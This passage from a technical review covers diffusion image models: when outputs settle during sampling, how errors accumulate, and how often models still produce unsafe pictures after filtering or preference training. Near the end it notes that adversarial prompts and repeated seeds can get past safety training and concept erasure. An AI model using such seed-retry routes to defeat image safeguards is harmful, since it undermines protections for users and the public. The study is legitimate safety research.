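This curvature is negative before the split, so the score pulls nearby runs back to x*, and positive afterwards, so the score pushes them away. In the example, the curvature at 0 is −1/sₜ² + mₜ²/sₜ⁴, where mₜ is the distance of each noisy cluster's centre from zero and sₜ is the cluster's standard deviation. It is zero at the split, when mₜ = sₜ.

For a deterministic sampler, Stančević and Ambrogioni then linearise the motion around x*. Over a short interval τ of the run, a small gap δ along v changes as

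δ(τ) ≈ e^(λτ) δ(0)

so it grows exponentially while λ is positive. In the two-cluster example, λ equals 1 plus the curvature. The 1 comes from undoing the shrinking in the forward process, and it explains why both gaps in the table have already widened a little at t = 1.14. Right at the centre, λ is 1 at the time of the split, 5.9 at t = 0.5 and 141 at the end. A run feels these rates only while it stays near the ridge, so the pair at ±0.05 separates by a factor of 42 and not by millions.

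A picture can vary in thousands of directions, and the landscape has its own curvature along each. At a split, the curvature along one or a few directions makes gaps between runs grow, while gaps in the remaining directions can keep shrinking. Stančević and Ambrogioni also consider data with one example, where every run converges on that example and every difference disappears. They show that for any data, the divergence of the score, which is the sum of the curvatures over all directions, is never positive on average. If the forward process adds noise without shrinking the data, the reverse flow therefore squeezes nearby runs together on average, even while it drives some of them apart.

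Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, study the split for data with very many dimensions and two main classes. They call it speciation, and estimate its time from the data alone:

t = ½ log Λ

Here Λ is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. The two-cluster example has Λ = 9.25, which gives an estimate of 1.11, close to the exact 1.14. Their derivation uses only the distribution of the noisy data at each time, so the estimate applies to samplers with and without step noise. They also describe a later transition, called collapse, after which each run moves toward one particular training picture. Collapse occurs when the network has learned the exact score of a limited training set. Avoiding it with such a score would take a number of training examples that grows exponentially with the dimension. Practical networks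 learn a smoother score, which together with a large training set keeps them from reproducing their training data.

The symmetric split is a special case. Mirafzali and Marinescu note that when the two clusters have unequal weights, the original valley remains and a second one appears beside it. This case is more realistic when the forbidden kind of output is rare in the data. The time of the split also depends on the forward process. In *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance*, Lu and Tang (2026) made speciation happen earlier by adding a rotating motion to the noising, though they tested this only on mixtures of Gaussians.

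### How step noise changes the picture

In the two-cluster example, adding noise at each step removes nearly all the influence of the initial noise, so later draws mostly decide which cluster a sample ends in. Suppose the run begins at t = 5, where the data have a weight of less than 0.01. From a start at +2, the deterministic sampler always ends in the right-hand cluster, while the sampler with step noise ends there only 52% of the time.

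A version of Ho and colleagues' portrait test can show which draws matter. It makes two copies of a run's state at time t and finishes each with fresh step noise. If the copies nearly always end in the same cluster, the cluster was largely determined by time t. Copies made at t = 2 agree 57% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from unrelated runs. Agreement rises to 78% for copies made at the split and 98% for copies made at t = 0.5. So the step noise added between roughly t = 2 and t = 0.5 mostly determines the cluster, and noise added after that mainly changes where in the cluster the run ends.

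Near the split, the landscape is almost flat along the direction that separates the clusters. Stančević and Ambrogioni explain that the score is weak there and temporarily stops suppressing random fluctuations, which then determine the branch. They compare the process to a game of Twenty Questions in which nobody has chosen a word and the answers are random.

If only the left cluster is permitted, half of the runs still fail with either sampler, but the failures become predictable at different times. Without step noise, the initial noise already determines whether a run will fail, whereas with step noise nobody can predict failure much better than chance until the run approaches the split.

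### Critical windows in image models

Biroli and colleagues ran the copying test on trained image models. They trained each diffusion model on a pair of classes, such as pandas and seashores from ImageNet, drawn from four image collections. A separate classifier, more than 95% accurate, judged whether two copies of a run ended in the same class. Agreement rose from 50% for copies made early to nearly 100% for copies made late, and the rise came around the time predicted from Λ. The predicted time ranged from 0.56 for ImageNet pictures 16 pixels wide to 2.05 for larger pictures from the LSUN collection. When they measured time in multiples of the predicted time, the agreement curves for the different collections looked much alike.

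A critical window is a short interval in which a feature of the output becomes settled. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, use a slightly different test. They take a finished picture, add noise up to time t, denoise it again, and check whether the new picture shares a given feature with the original. This test also works for deterministic samplers, because the added noise supplies fresh randomness.

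Li and Chen tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 250 pictures of a car in an empty street and 500 noise steps, using CLIP to label the features. Adding noise up to step 490 instead of step 480 reduced agreement on the background by 25%. Agreement on the car's size fell by 15% between steps 470 and 490, and agreement on its colour fell less sharply, between steps 450 and 470. Since generation runs from step 500 down to step 1, the background and size were settled within roughly the first 30 steps and the colour shortly afterwards.

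In a second experiment, Li and Chen used 200 portraits of laboratory technicians and 100 noise steps. When they noised the portraits to step 80 and generated new ones from them, more than 80% of the new portraits showed a person of the same gender as the original, according to CLIP. When they noised to step 84, only about half did, so most of the change happened within four steps. Both experiments rely on a single prompt and on CLIP's labels, and the change could happen at different steps for other prompts.

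Proofs also show that such windows exist. Some amount of noise may hide the difference between brown cats and other cats while leaving noisy cats easy to tell from everything else. Noising a brown cat by that amount and denoising it should then give a random cat. Li and Chen prove this for mixtures whose components each have a single, well-behaved peak. For Gaussian components of equal width, the timing of the window depends mainly on the logarithms of the distances between the components. Kinds that lie far apart separate earlier in the run than similar kinds.

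Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, prove a stronger version without assumptions about the shape of the data. They measure the difference between two distributions by total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. Noisy brown cats and noisy cats must differ by at most ε, and noisy cats and noisy non-cats by at least 1 − ε². The denoised pictures then differ from ordinary cats by at most

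ε (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where W is the total weight of the non-cats divided by that of the cats. The number of pixels does not appear in the bound.

However, the bound is weak for rare kinds of output. If one picture in a thousand were a cat, W would be 999, and the bound would be uninformative unless ε were below about 0.0014. The theory also allows wider windows than the experiments found. For two Gaussian clusters with unit variance and ε = 0.1, the formulas of Li, Karan and Chen give a window of about 4.4 units of forward time in any dimension, while Biroli and colleagues' entire noising process lasts about 5 units.

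### What the initial noise fixes in a picture

Many image services sample with few steps and little or no step noise, so the initial noise has a large effect on the picture. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) measured this effect in about 46 million pictures, generated from 1,024 seeds and more than 22,000 prompts with two models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo, which makes a picture in a single step. For each model, a classifier trained on some of the pictures could identify the seed behind a new one with more than 99.9% accuracy, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

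Certain seeds tended to give greyscale pictures across different prompts, while others gave large areas of white sky or a border around the image. For a given type of object, such as a horse or a bowl, the seed largely determined its position, size and apparent distance, and adding an adjective to the prompt changed little. Image quality also varied by seed, with the best seed for Stable Diffusion 2.0 reaching an FID of 21.60 and the worst 31.97. The ranking of seeds was similar on a second set of prompts.

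One of the study's tests resembles an output constraint. The researchers masked an object in a photograph and asked a model to fill the gap with a clear background. With some seeds, the model repeatedly added unwanted text instead. A developer who wants no text in such pictures could make it appear less often by avoiding those seeds, at least for similar requests.

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* also reports that changing the seed partway through a run had no visible effect. The test used DDIM, which by default adds no noise at each step, so it cannot show that step noise is unimportant.

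*Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that images of a lion and a cat generated from the same seed often share pose, colours and composition. According to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), some initial noises lead to pictures that match the prompt even under weak classifier-free guidance, while others lead to pictures that drift from it even under strong guidance.

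Showing that small differences grow requires comparing starting points that are close together, so comparing random seeds is not enough. For a 32×32 colour image, each draw of initial noise lies about 55 units from the origin, and two independent draws lie about 78 units apart. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* mentions earlier work in which slight changes to the initial noise greatly altered the image, so some starting points are this sensitive.

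The effect of a small change to the initial noise seems to depend heavily on its direction. In *The Determinism of Randomness*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that changes in certain directions strongly alter what a picture shows, while changes in many other directions are barely noticeable. They explain this with a geometric model in which only a few directions affect the picture's meaning. The sampler can map different starts to different pixel arrays, but many of those arrays show the same thing to a viewer. Yan and colleagues assume that there are few meaningful directions and do not measure their number, because calculating the necessary derivatives would take too much computation. Their account fits the theory of splits, in which gaps grow along the few directions that separate one kind of output from another.

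### Does unsafe content have a critical window?

To enforce constraints on content, it would help to know the point in a run at which an unsafe picture becomes nearly inevitable. A safety check before that point could miss the problem, and a correction long after it might be too late to change the subject of the picture. The theory in *Blink of an eye* allows "safe" and "unsafe" as the two kinds of output, but its worked example of harmful output concerns language models, where the first few words can determine whether the model refuses or gives a harmful answer. In image models, Li and Chen, and Biroli and colleagues, measured windows for class, background, size, colour and gender, but not for nudity or violence.

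The initial noise affects whether unsafe content appears. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) examined models that developers had edited to remove a concept such as nudity. With the same prompt, the concept was absent for some initial noises and came back for others. The researchers drew the noise at random and didn't search for noise that would defeat the edit. The draws that brought the concept back clustered in particular regions of the noise space. The results don't show when during the run the content becomes settled.

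Detectors can find signs of unsafe content early. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) trained a classifier on the noise the network predicts partway through a run. Predictions from timestep 5 already separated unsafe from safe generations well, and those from timestep 50 did only slightly better. However, the comparison used openly unsafe prompts, and the prompt influences the predicted noise from the first step. The classifier may therefore have detected the unsafe request, so its early accuracy is weak evidence that the image itself was already unsafe.

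Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, examine the emerging picture more directly by decoding the denoised estimate into pixels partway through a run and giving it to two existing checkers, a nudity detector and OpenAI's moderation model. This gives a usable warning before the run ends. Early denoised estimates average over many possible pictures, so a low score early in the run could mean either that the final picture will be safe or that the outcome is still open.

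Experiments that intervene during the run come closer to measuring a commitment time. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) reports that when the prompt changes late in a run, the picture largely keeps the characteristics set in the early steps. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) varied when a safety correction to the prompt began, in runs that count down from step 100. Starting at step 100 removed unsafe content but lost some texture and colour. Starting at step 80 gave the best balance between removing nudity and keeping detail, so nudity was still avoidable in many pictures after a fifth of the run. This doesn't show that the outcome was still undecided at step 80, because a strong enough correction might reverse an outcome that ordinary step noise would leave alone.

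The copying test would answer the question more directly. A researcher could choose a prompt for which about half of the pictures are unsafe, copy runs at many points during sampling, and record how often the two copies receive the same verdict. A sudden rise in agreement would mark a critical window, which might come at different times for different prompts.

Some kinds of harm may show no sudden rise. Li and Chen point out that their theorems require clearly separated groups and do not cover features that vary by degree, such as shades of colour. The amount of blood or bare skin in a picture also varies by degree. If a picture is near the limit of what a policy allows, changes in detail could still affect whether it is allowed long after the composition has settled.

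## How errors build up over the denoising steps

The two-cluster example used the exact score, so its runs differed only in their random draws. A trained network gets the score slightly wrong at every step, and each step starts from the result of the one before. Over 1,000 steps, these errors can accumulate, whether or not the sampler adds noise at each step.

### Training states and sampling states

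The network is trained on real pictures mixed with noise, but during sampling it receives arrays that it helped to produce, which carry the errors of all earlier steps. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The term comes from work on text generators, which learn to continue sentences written by people but have to continue their own when in use.

*Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (Ning et al., 2023) was the first paper to study the problem in diffusion models. The researchers noised real 32-pixel pictures up to a chosen step, denoised them again and compared 50,000 results with real pictures using FID. FID rose from 0.98 after 100 denoising steps to 1.81 after 300 and 3.54 after 1,000, whereas with a perfect network and small enough steps it would stay near zero wherever the run began. Longer runs therefore end with more total error. The figures don't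 show that any single error grows, because the total would also rise if each step only added a small error of its own.

The Gaussian approximation used at each denoising step is more accurate when the steps are small, yet models trained with 1,000 steps mostly produced their best images when sampled with 100 to 300. Ning and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between the accuracy of small steps and the errors that accumulate over many of them.

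Their remedy takes two lines of code. During training, the program adds some extra noise ξ to the network's input:

yₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) (ε + γξ)

The network still has to predict only ε, so it learns to give nearly the same output when its input is slightly off, as it will be during sampling. In the test above, this lowered the FID after 1,000 steps from 3.54 to 2.74.

### Do errors add up or multiply?

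Li and van der Schaar (2023), in *On Error Propagation of Diffusion Models*, separate the error of one step from the error that the sampler has built up so far. Let p be the distribution of states during sampling and q the distribution during training. Both definitions use the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is zero only if the two are equal. The modular error of step t is

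Mₜ = E[KL(p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) ‖ q(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ))]

where E is the average over the states xₜ that the sampler reaches. It measures how wrong this one step is, given its input. The cumulative error after the step is

Cₜ = KL(p(xₜ₋₁) ‖ q(xₜ₋₁))

and at the end of the run it measures the gap between generated pictures and real ones. Li and van der Schaar's main theorem relates the two:

Cₜ ≥ Cₜ₊₁ + Mₜ

If this holds, every step passes on all the error it receives and adds its own. The proof assumes that the spread of the sampler's states, measured by entropy, never increases during the run, and that the network's output follows a standard Gaussian whatever the input. The second assumption can't hold exactly, because the network learns to output an average of the possible noises, and averages vary less than the noises do.

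A general property of the KL divergence gives the opposite inequality. For the pair of states (xₜ, xₜ₋₁), the divergence between p and q is exactly Cₜ₊₁ + Mₜ. Leaving xₜ out of the comparison cannot increase this divergence, so Cₜ ≤ Cₜ₊₁ + Mₜ for any network. Li and van der Schaar's inequality can therefore hold only when the two sides are equal. In general, a step may remove part of the error it receives, and the cumulative error, measured by KL divergence, is never more than the sum of the modular errors.

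The modular errors can still grow, because they depend on the states that the sampler reaches. If early errors carry a run to states that the network handles badly, its later steps will be less accurate. The sum also gives no useful bound for a deterministic sampler, which moves each state to a single point and so makes the modular error infinite.

The KL divergence between image distributions cannot be computed directly, so Li and van der Schaar estimated the cumulative error with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of samples. At each denoising step, they compared 1,000 of the model's samples with 1,000 noised real images. The discrepancy rose rapidly towards the end of sampling on both image datasets they tested. Part of this rise may come from the fading noise, because heavy noise makes any two sets of images look alike. When they added a penalty on the cumulative error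 to the training, FID fell from 3.61 to 2.93 on one dataset and from 3.62 to 2.55 on the other.

### Corrections during sampling

Retraining a large model is expensive, so several later methods correct the sampler instead. Ning, Li and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Elucidating the Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* that errors in the denoised estimate leave too much noise in the next state. On a dataset of 32×32-pixel images, this excess grew towards the end of the sampling run. The network's noise estimates were also consistently larger during sampling than during training. Their correction, Epsilon Scaling, shrinks each noise estimate slightly.

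The drift affects coarse and fine features differently, as Yu and Zhan (2025) found in *Frequency Regulation for Exposure Bias Mitigation in Diffusion Models*. They used a wavelet transform, which splits a picture into broad shapes and fine detail. The broad shapes were too weak throughout the run, while the detail became too weak only near the end. Their method strengthens the broad shapes for most of the run and the detail in the last part, adding about 0.4% to the sampling time.

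Yu and Zhan compared the corrections on ADM, a widely used image model, using the same collection of 32-pixel images. The table gives the FID for each number of sampling steps.

| Correction | Needs retraining? | 20 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.36 | 6.57 | 4.43 |
| Input perturbation | Yes | 6.89 | 4.25 | 2.92 |
| Epsilon Scaling | No | 5.15 | 3.37 | 2.49 |
| Frequency regulation | No | 4.56 | 2.65 | 2.25 |

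These runs use few steps, so some of the gain probably comes from compensating for large steps. The uncorrected model's FID improves from 10.36 to 4.43 when it takes 50 steps instead of 20. FID doesn't count violations, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean that fewer outputs break a particular rule.

### Training on the sampler's own runs

*Integration Matters* fine-tunes the network on complete sampling runs. Each run starts from random noise and uses the same denoising steps as the finished model. The method then measures how badly the output violates the constraint, traces the violation back through every step, and adjusts the network. It keeps the usual denoising objective so that the outputs still resemble the data.

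One test involved ten balls bouncing in a box for 100 time steps, under the constraints that no ball may leave the box and no two may overlap. All the training examples obeyed both rules, but the standard model had an overlap rate of 39.82% and a boundary violation rate of 6.01%. Fine-tuning on complete sampling runs reduced both rates to 0.01%. With a rival method, which penalised violations on noised training examples, the rates were 29.15% and 6.40%. *Integration Matters* argues that such a penalty provides hardly any training signal because violations appear mainly during sampling runs.

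In a test on real traffic, the share of predicted vehicle movements that left the road fell from 9.03% to 0.30%, and the collision rate fell from 0.42% to 0.00%. The predictions also became less varied. The lower rates can't be attributed only to running the model on its own states, because the method also gives the network a signal at each step that points away from violations. The remaining rates are low, but the training minimises an average, so it doesn't guarantee that any individual sample will satisfy the constraints.

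### A small training error with an unstable sampler

Zhou (2026) proves in *Score Accuracy Along the Forward Diffusion Does Not Certify Numerical Stability* that for any positive level of average error, however small, some score meets it and still makes the sampler unstable. A low training error therefore doesn't make all these corrections unnecessary.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that every training example is the number 0, so the correct denoised estimate is always 0. The network is right about this near zero, but far away it returns −0.02x³. Each step moves a tenth of the way from the current state to the denoised estimate:

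new state = 0.9x + 0.1 × (denoised estimate) + noise

The flaw pulls a distant state in the right direction, towards zero, but too strongly. Without noise, a run at 25 jumps past zero to about −9 and then settles down. A run at 35 jumps past zero to −54, further out than it started. The pull is stronger there, so each jump overshoots further, and the next states are about 270, −39,000 and 120 billion.

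The instability comes from combining a flawed score with steps of finite size. With infinitely small steps, the pull would weaken as the run approached zero, and the run would remain stable. The flaw adds little to the training error, which is an average over noised training data that almost never lie so far from zero. Moving the flaw further out makes its contribution as small as desired.

Zhou then considers increasing the number of steps, K. A run has to start further out to be caught, which is less likely, but a caught run has more steps in which to grow. For a cubic flaw like the one above, the logarithm of the final size grows like 3ᴷ, whereas the logarithm of the improbability grows only in proportion to K. The increase in size therefore outweighs the decrease in probability, and the average size of the outputs tends to infinity.

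The probability of a blow-up still tends to zero. In the example, if the starting point is drawn from a standard Gaussian, the chance that it lies beyond 35 is below 1 in 10²⁶⁷. Zhou's theorem therefore concerns what can be proved from a low training error, and it doesn't estimate how often real samplers fail in this way.

Zhou proves the same result for the probability-flow equation, which has no step noise, because an extreme initial draw is enough to put a run in the flawed region. Comparing the training errors of two models also doesn't show which is more stable, because adding a small constant to the exact score can produce the same average error as the distant flaw while leaving the sampler stable.

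Zhou shows that a standard small image network, DiT-S/2, can represent flaws of this kind with suitable parameters. For any one such network, the average output size stays bounded as the steps get finer, so the divergence requires a sequence of networks with increasingly remote flaws. The proof does not establish whether ordinary training would ever produce such parameters.

### Keeping the denoised estimate in range

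Zhou's remedy works when the data lie in a known, bounded set C that is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The exact denoised estimate is an average of clean examples, so it lies in C. At each step, the sampler replaces the network's estimate with the nearest point in C. This projection can't move the estimate further from the correct one, so it does not increase the training error.

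Apart from the noise, the next state now lies between the current state and a point in C. If C is the range from −1 to 1, the run that started at 35 moves to 31.4, then to 28.2, and keeps moving inwards. Zhou proves that the average output size then stays bounded no matter how many steps the sampler takes.

For pictures with pixel values between −1 and 1, the projection clips each pixel of the denoised estimate to that range. Developers of image generators already did this as a rule of thumb, and Zhou's result gives a reason for it. Clipping only the finished picture would hide an explosion without preventing it.

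Zhou tested the mechanism with four small networks on 8×8 pictures whose pixels were all zero. Zhou trained the networks to be accurate on ordinary noisy states but deliberately gave them a flaw far from those states. In ordinary runs, the networks stayed close to the exact sampler, with a typical error of 0.01 to 0.02. Zhou then started runs inside the flawed region, with typical pixel values of 35 to 46. Over eight steps, these values grew by a factor of 8 to 15. With projection, they instead fell to between 2.6 and 3.7. Because Zhou put the runs in the flawed region, the test doesn't measure how often a run would get there by itself.

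This kind of projection limits the size of deviations, but C usually contains many forbidden outputs. For example, if C is the set of images with pixel values between −1 and 1, it includes every indecent photograph.

### What the average error says about violations

A low training error does put some limit on the violation rate of a sampler with step noise. Total variation covers every event, including a violation, so the sampler's violation rate can exceed the rate in the data by at most the total variation between the two distributions. For infinitely small steps and a run that starts from the right distribution, Zhou's argument gives

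total variation ≤ ½ √S

where S is the average squared error of the score, summed over the run.

This limit is too loose to help with rare violations. Keeping the excess below 1 in 10,000 would require S to be below 4 × 10⁻⁸. Zhou's test networks had average squared errors between 0.002 and 0.007, even on very simple data. At those errors, the limit only keeps the excess below about 2% to 4%. The networks' true violation rates could be far lower, but the average error isn't enough to show that.

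The bound also covers only how often violations occur, and Zhou's example shows that they can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a rule caps the average amount by which a robot exceeds its speed limit. A sampler with a violation rate of practically zero could still break this rule by any margin if its rare violations were fast enough.

This kind of guarantee is not useful for exact equations, such as the fixed total brightness in Li, Sahu and colleagues' experiments. Mirafzali and Marinescu explain that many of the theorems compare the sampler's output with slightly noised data. If the original data lie on an infinitely thin set, the total variation distance between them and the output can be 1, the largest possible value. The theorems may still guarantee that the output closely matches the noised data, but the added noise is enough to break the equation.

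Deterministic samplers need stronger assumptions. Mirafzali and Marinescu cite a published counterexample in which the average error of the score is small but the sampler's distribution is far from the correct one in total variation. The available proofs also require the network to capture how the score changes from one point to the next, which standard training does not measure.

### When step noise removes earlier errors

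The noise added at each step can correct earlier errors as well as make the output less predictable. Suppose the data form a single bell-shaped cluster with a standard deviation of 0.5, earlier errors have displaced a run by one standard deviation at t = 1, and the score is exact from then on. The deterministic sampler preserves the run's rank among all runs, so its output is still off by one standard deviation. With step noise, the average displacement at the end is only 0.19 standard deviations, because the fresh noise gradually replaces the information in the state at t = 1, including the error.

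*Restart Sampling for Improving Generative Processes* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) analyses this effect for general data. It measures error by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that samples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The error at the end of a stretch of steps has two parts. The first comes from errors made before the stretch. In the upper bound for the deterministic sampler, this part carries over in full, while the noise added at each step of the stochastic sampler multiplies it by a factor below 1. The second part comes from the stretch itself and includes a term proportional to the step size δ for the deterministic sampler and to √δ for the stochastic one, so the stochastic sampler's term is larger when δ is small. Both samplers also keep making errors because the network is imperfect.

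This suggests that deterministic samplers should do better with few steps and stochastic ones with many. However, the theorem compares upper bounds, and the reduction it guarantees for ordinary step noise is tiny, less than one part in 70 billion at the noise levels Xu and colleagues use for 32×32-pixel images. The evidence for error correction therefore comes mainly from experiments.

The Restart sampler separates the two effects. It follows the deterministic equation nearly to the end, adds a large amount of noise at once, and denoises again. It can repeat the adding of noise and the denoising several times. Each repetition removes some of the earlier error but adds a little new error, so FID first improves with more repetitions and then gets worse. On an older model for 32-pixel images, Restart matched the best previous stochastic sampler with a tenth of the network evaluations.

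With a stronger model, EDM, the stochastic sampler did worse than the deterministic one, so more noise is not always better. The deterministic sampler reached an FID of 1.97 with either 35 or 63 network evaluations, while the stochastic sampler reached 2.45 with 35 and 2.27 with 63. A more accurate network leaves less earlier error to remove, so the extra error from noisy steps can outweigh the benefit. Restart reached 1.90 with 43 evaluations.

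Later work mostly agrees that deterministic samplers have the advantage in short runs. *On the Collapse Errors Induced by the Deterministic Sampler for Diffusion Models* (2025) criticizes them but acknowledges that they need far fewer steps and give more stable quality when steps are few. *Adaptive Stochastic Coefficients for Accelerating Diffusion Sampling* (2025) aims to speed up stochastic samplers by varying the amount of noise at each step, and derives a tighter error bound for its version.

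The speed gap between stochastic and deterministic samplers may not be permanent. *Stochastic Sampling for Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) looks for stochastic methods whose error shrinks faster as the steps get smaller. Some of the proofs that Mirafzali and Marinescu survey already give a total variation error roughly proportional to 1/K for both kinds of sampler, where K is the number of steps. The network's errors add to this.

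In current practice, a deterministic sampler is usually better when there are only a few dozen steps or the network is very accurate. Adding noise at each step helps most when the network is less accurate and there is time for hundreds of steps. However, these comparisons use FID, and the better sampler could be different when measured by how often samples violate a specific constraint.

Step noise also rarely changes an outcome that earlier steps have settled. In the two-cluster example, noise added after t = 0.5 hardly ever changed the cluster, so it would rarely have corrected an early error that had already moved the run to the forbidden cluster.

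## How often models still violate constraints after safety training

Most studies of accumulated errors measure image quality, which doesn't show how many pictures break a rule. To measure the violation rate, researchers sample a model thousands of times and label every picture. They have done this for three ways of making a model safer before anyone uses it: removing unsafe pictures from the training data, training the model to produce safe pictures more often, and concept erasure, which edits the model to stop it from producing a chosen kind of content.

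### Filtering the training data

A perfectly trained model reproduces whatever violations its training data contain, so removing them is an obvious remedy. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a flow-matching image generator with 1.2 billion parameters from scratch on each of seven collections that differed only in size and share of unsafe pictures. A classifier called LlavaGuard labelled 1.2% of the nearly 8 million original pictures as unsafe, in nine categories such as violence, nudity and self-harm. The researchers removed the unsafe pictures from one collection and duplicated them in two others to raise their share to 5% and 9.6%.

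Each model then made 10,000 pictures, one per prompt. Of the prompts, 1,000 were harmless and 9,000 were adversarial, meaning that they were likely to draw out unsafe content. Many of these came from websites where people share the prompts they use. LlavaGuard judged the results:

| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Adversarial prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
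| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% (original) | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

On adversarial prompts, filtering the original collection removed about a fifth of the violations. On harmless prompts, the rate stayed near 1% regardless of the training data, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to classifier errors. They also say that unsafe content was amplified 17-fold, from 1.2% of training pictures to 20.6% of outputs. That comparison is misleading because nine in ten test prompts were chosen to elicit unsafe content, and the model trained without any flagged pictures already had a rate of 16.6%.

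The share of unsafe pictures in the training data affected the rate of unsafe outputs more than their number did. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to a rate of 20.6% in the full collection and 26.2% in a collection of 1 million. The effect also varied by type of content. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training pictures but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 percentage points between the filtered and original models, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. For hate and self-harm, the output rate showed no clear relation to the training data.

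The 16.6% floor could have come from unsafe pictures that LlavaGuard missed. To check this, Friedrich and colleagues kept only pictures that four classifiers all accepted, which removed another 14.7% of the filtered collection. The rate fell only to 13.6%. These training pictures were all AI-generated. Training on 1.5 million real photographs from the web, also filtered by LlavaGuard, gave a rate of 23.1%, so the floor was not specific to AI-generated pictures.

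Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model can compose unsafe pictures from safe parts. For example, a model that has learned to draw knives and people can draw a stabbing. Better training would not necessarily prevent this, because the training objective doesn't determine what a model should do with a prompt unlike any in its data.

Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality, and combining it with SafeCLIP, a text encoder trained to suppress unsafe meanings, lowered the remaining rate of unsafe pictures to 9.6%. But later training can undo the benefit. Developers often fine-tune a finished model on a small set of attractive pictures. When Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 3,100 pictures, all rated safe by the four classifiers, the filtered model's rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest that fine-tuning makes the model more capable and its pictures more realistic,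 which raises the measured rate even when the new data are harmless.

### A steady rate and an unpredictable picture

Friedrich and colleagues also generated 16 pictures from the filtered model for each of 256 of the prompts, each with a different seed. For 57% of the prompts, no pictures were unsafe; for 40%, some were; and for 2%, all were. In the mixed group, about a third of the pictures were unsafe, so nobody could predict from the prompt alone whether the next picture would be unsafe.

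The overall rate is much easier to predict, because the luck of individual pictures averages out. If prompt i has violation probability pᵢ, the expected rate over n prompts is the average of the pᵢ. With independent draws, the standard deviation of the measured rate is

√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

For 10,000 prompts with an average unsafe rate of 16.6%, the standard deviation of the measured rate is at most 0.37 percentage points. A second run with new seeds should give a rate within about 0.7 points of the expected rate, even if thousands of images change from safe to unsafe or back.

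The rate for a single prompt is much less certain. Sixteen safe pictures in a row are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 17%, so some of the prompts that never failed would probably fail with more seeds.

An appendix to *No Safe Dose* tests how much the overall rate varies across random seeds. The researchers trained the original and filtered models with five training seeds each, then sampled every trained copy with five generation seeds. The original model's 25 rates ranged from 20.6% to 22.9%. The filtered model's ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, with a standard deviation about seven times what independent draws would produce. One trained copy's rate ranged from 11.4% to 19.9% when only the generation seed changed.

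One possible explanation is that the pictures in a run were not independent. If a generation seed gives many prompts the same or related initial noise, their results will tend to vary together. The table may also contain an error, because for both models the first row and the first column list the same five rates, although they should come from different combinations of training and generation seeds. In a separate experiment, Friedrich and colleagues retrained the filtered model with two training seeds and measured 15.6% both times. The filtered model was safer on average in both experiments, but it remains unclear how much its rate varies between training runs.

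### Training a model to prefer safe pictures

Preference training starts from a finished model and a collection of picture pairs. Both pictures in a pair belong to the same prompt, and one of them is preferable. The usual method, Diffusion-DPO, keeps a frozen copy of the original network for comparison. The program adds noise to both pictures and measures how accurately each network estimates that noise. Let d(x) be the error of the network in training on picture x minus the error of the frozen copy. When the preferred picture is the safe one, the loss for a pair is

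log(1 + exp(−κ [d(harmful) − d(safe)]))

where κ is a positive constant. The loss falls when the network gets better at denoising the safe picture or worse at denoising the harmful one. It can come close to zero but never reach it, and training minimises its average over the pairs in the collection. Harmful pictures therefore become less likely, but nothing in the procedure makes them impossible.

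*AlignGuard* applied this method to safety, using harmful and safe examples generated for the purpose. *The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) criticises the way such pairs are usually made. If a program changes the prompt "nude woman" to "woman" and generates a new picture, the two pictures may differ in background, composition and quality as well as safety. The network can then learn that safe pictures should look worse.

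Ruan and colleagues instead repaint the harmful picture using a safe prompt, which preserves most of the scene. They rank the two pictures in each pair by a quality score minus λ times a harmfulness score. This protects image quality but also lets quality offset harm. Unless λ is large, an attractive harmful picture can score higher than a dull safe one, which a hard constraint would never allow.

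One harmful prompt can produce many different harmful pictures, depending on the initial noise, and a defence that works for some of them may fail for others. *Towards Seed-Robust Safety Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, presented at ICML 2026, addresses this with Noise Contrastive Diffusion, a method that trains on several harmful variants at once and accounts for some being worse than others. The paper reports an attack success rate of 6.2% "at the seed level", against 11.1% for the best earlier defences.

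An attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a harmful picture. "At the seed level" probably means that each picture counts as one attempt. Counting a prompt as a failure if any of its seeds gives a harmful picture can produce a very different number. In the test with 256 prompts, 15.6% of the pictures were unsafe, but 43% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture in 16 tries.

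If 6.2% is the rate per picture, someone who makes ten pictures from a harmful prompt has up to a 47% chance of getting at least one harmful result, compared with 69% at the earlier rate. Both chances are lower if the failures are concentrated in a few prompts. Either way, a user can exploit the remaining weaknesses by trying new seeds.

### Erasing a concept

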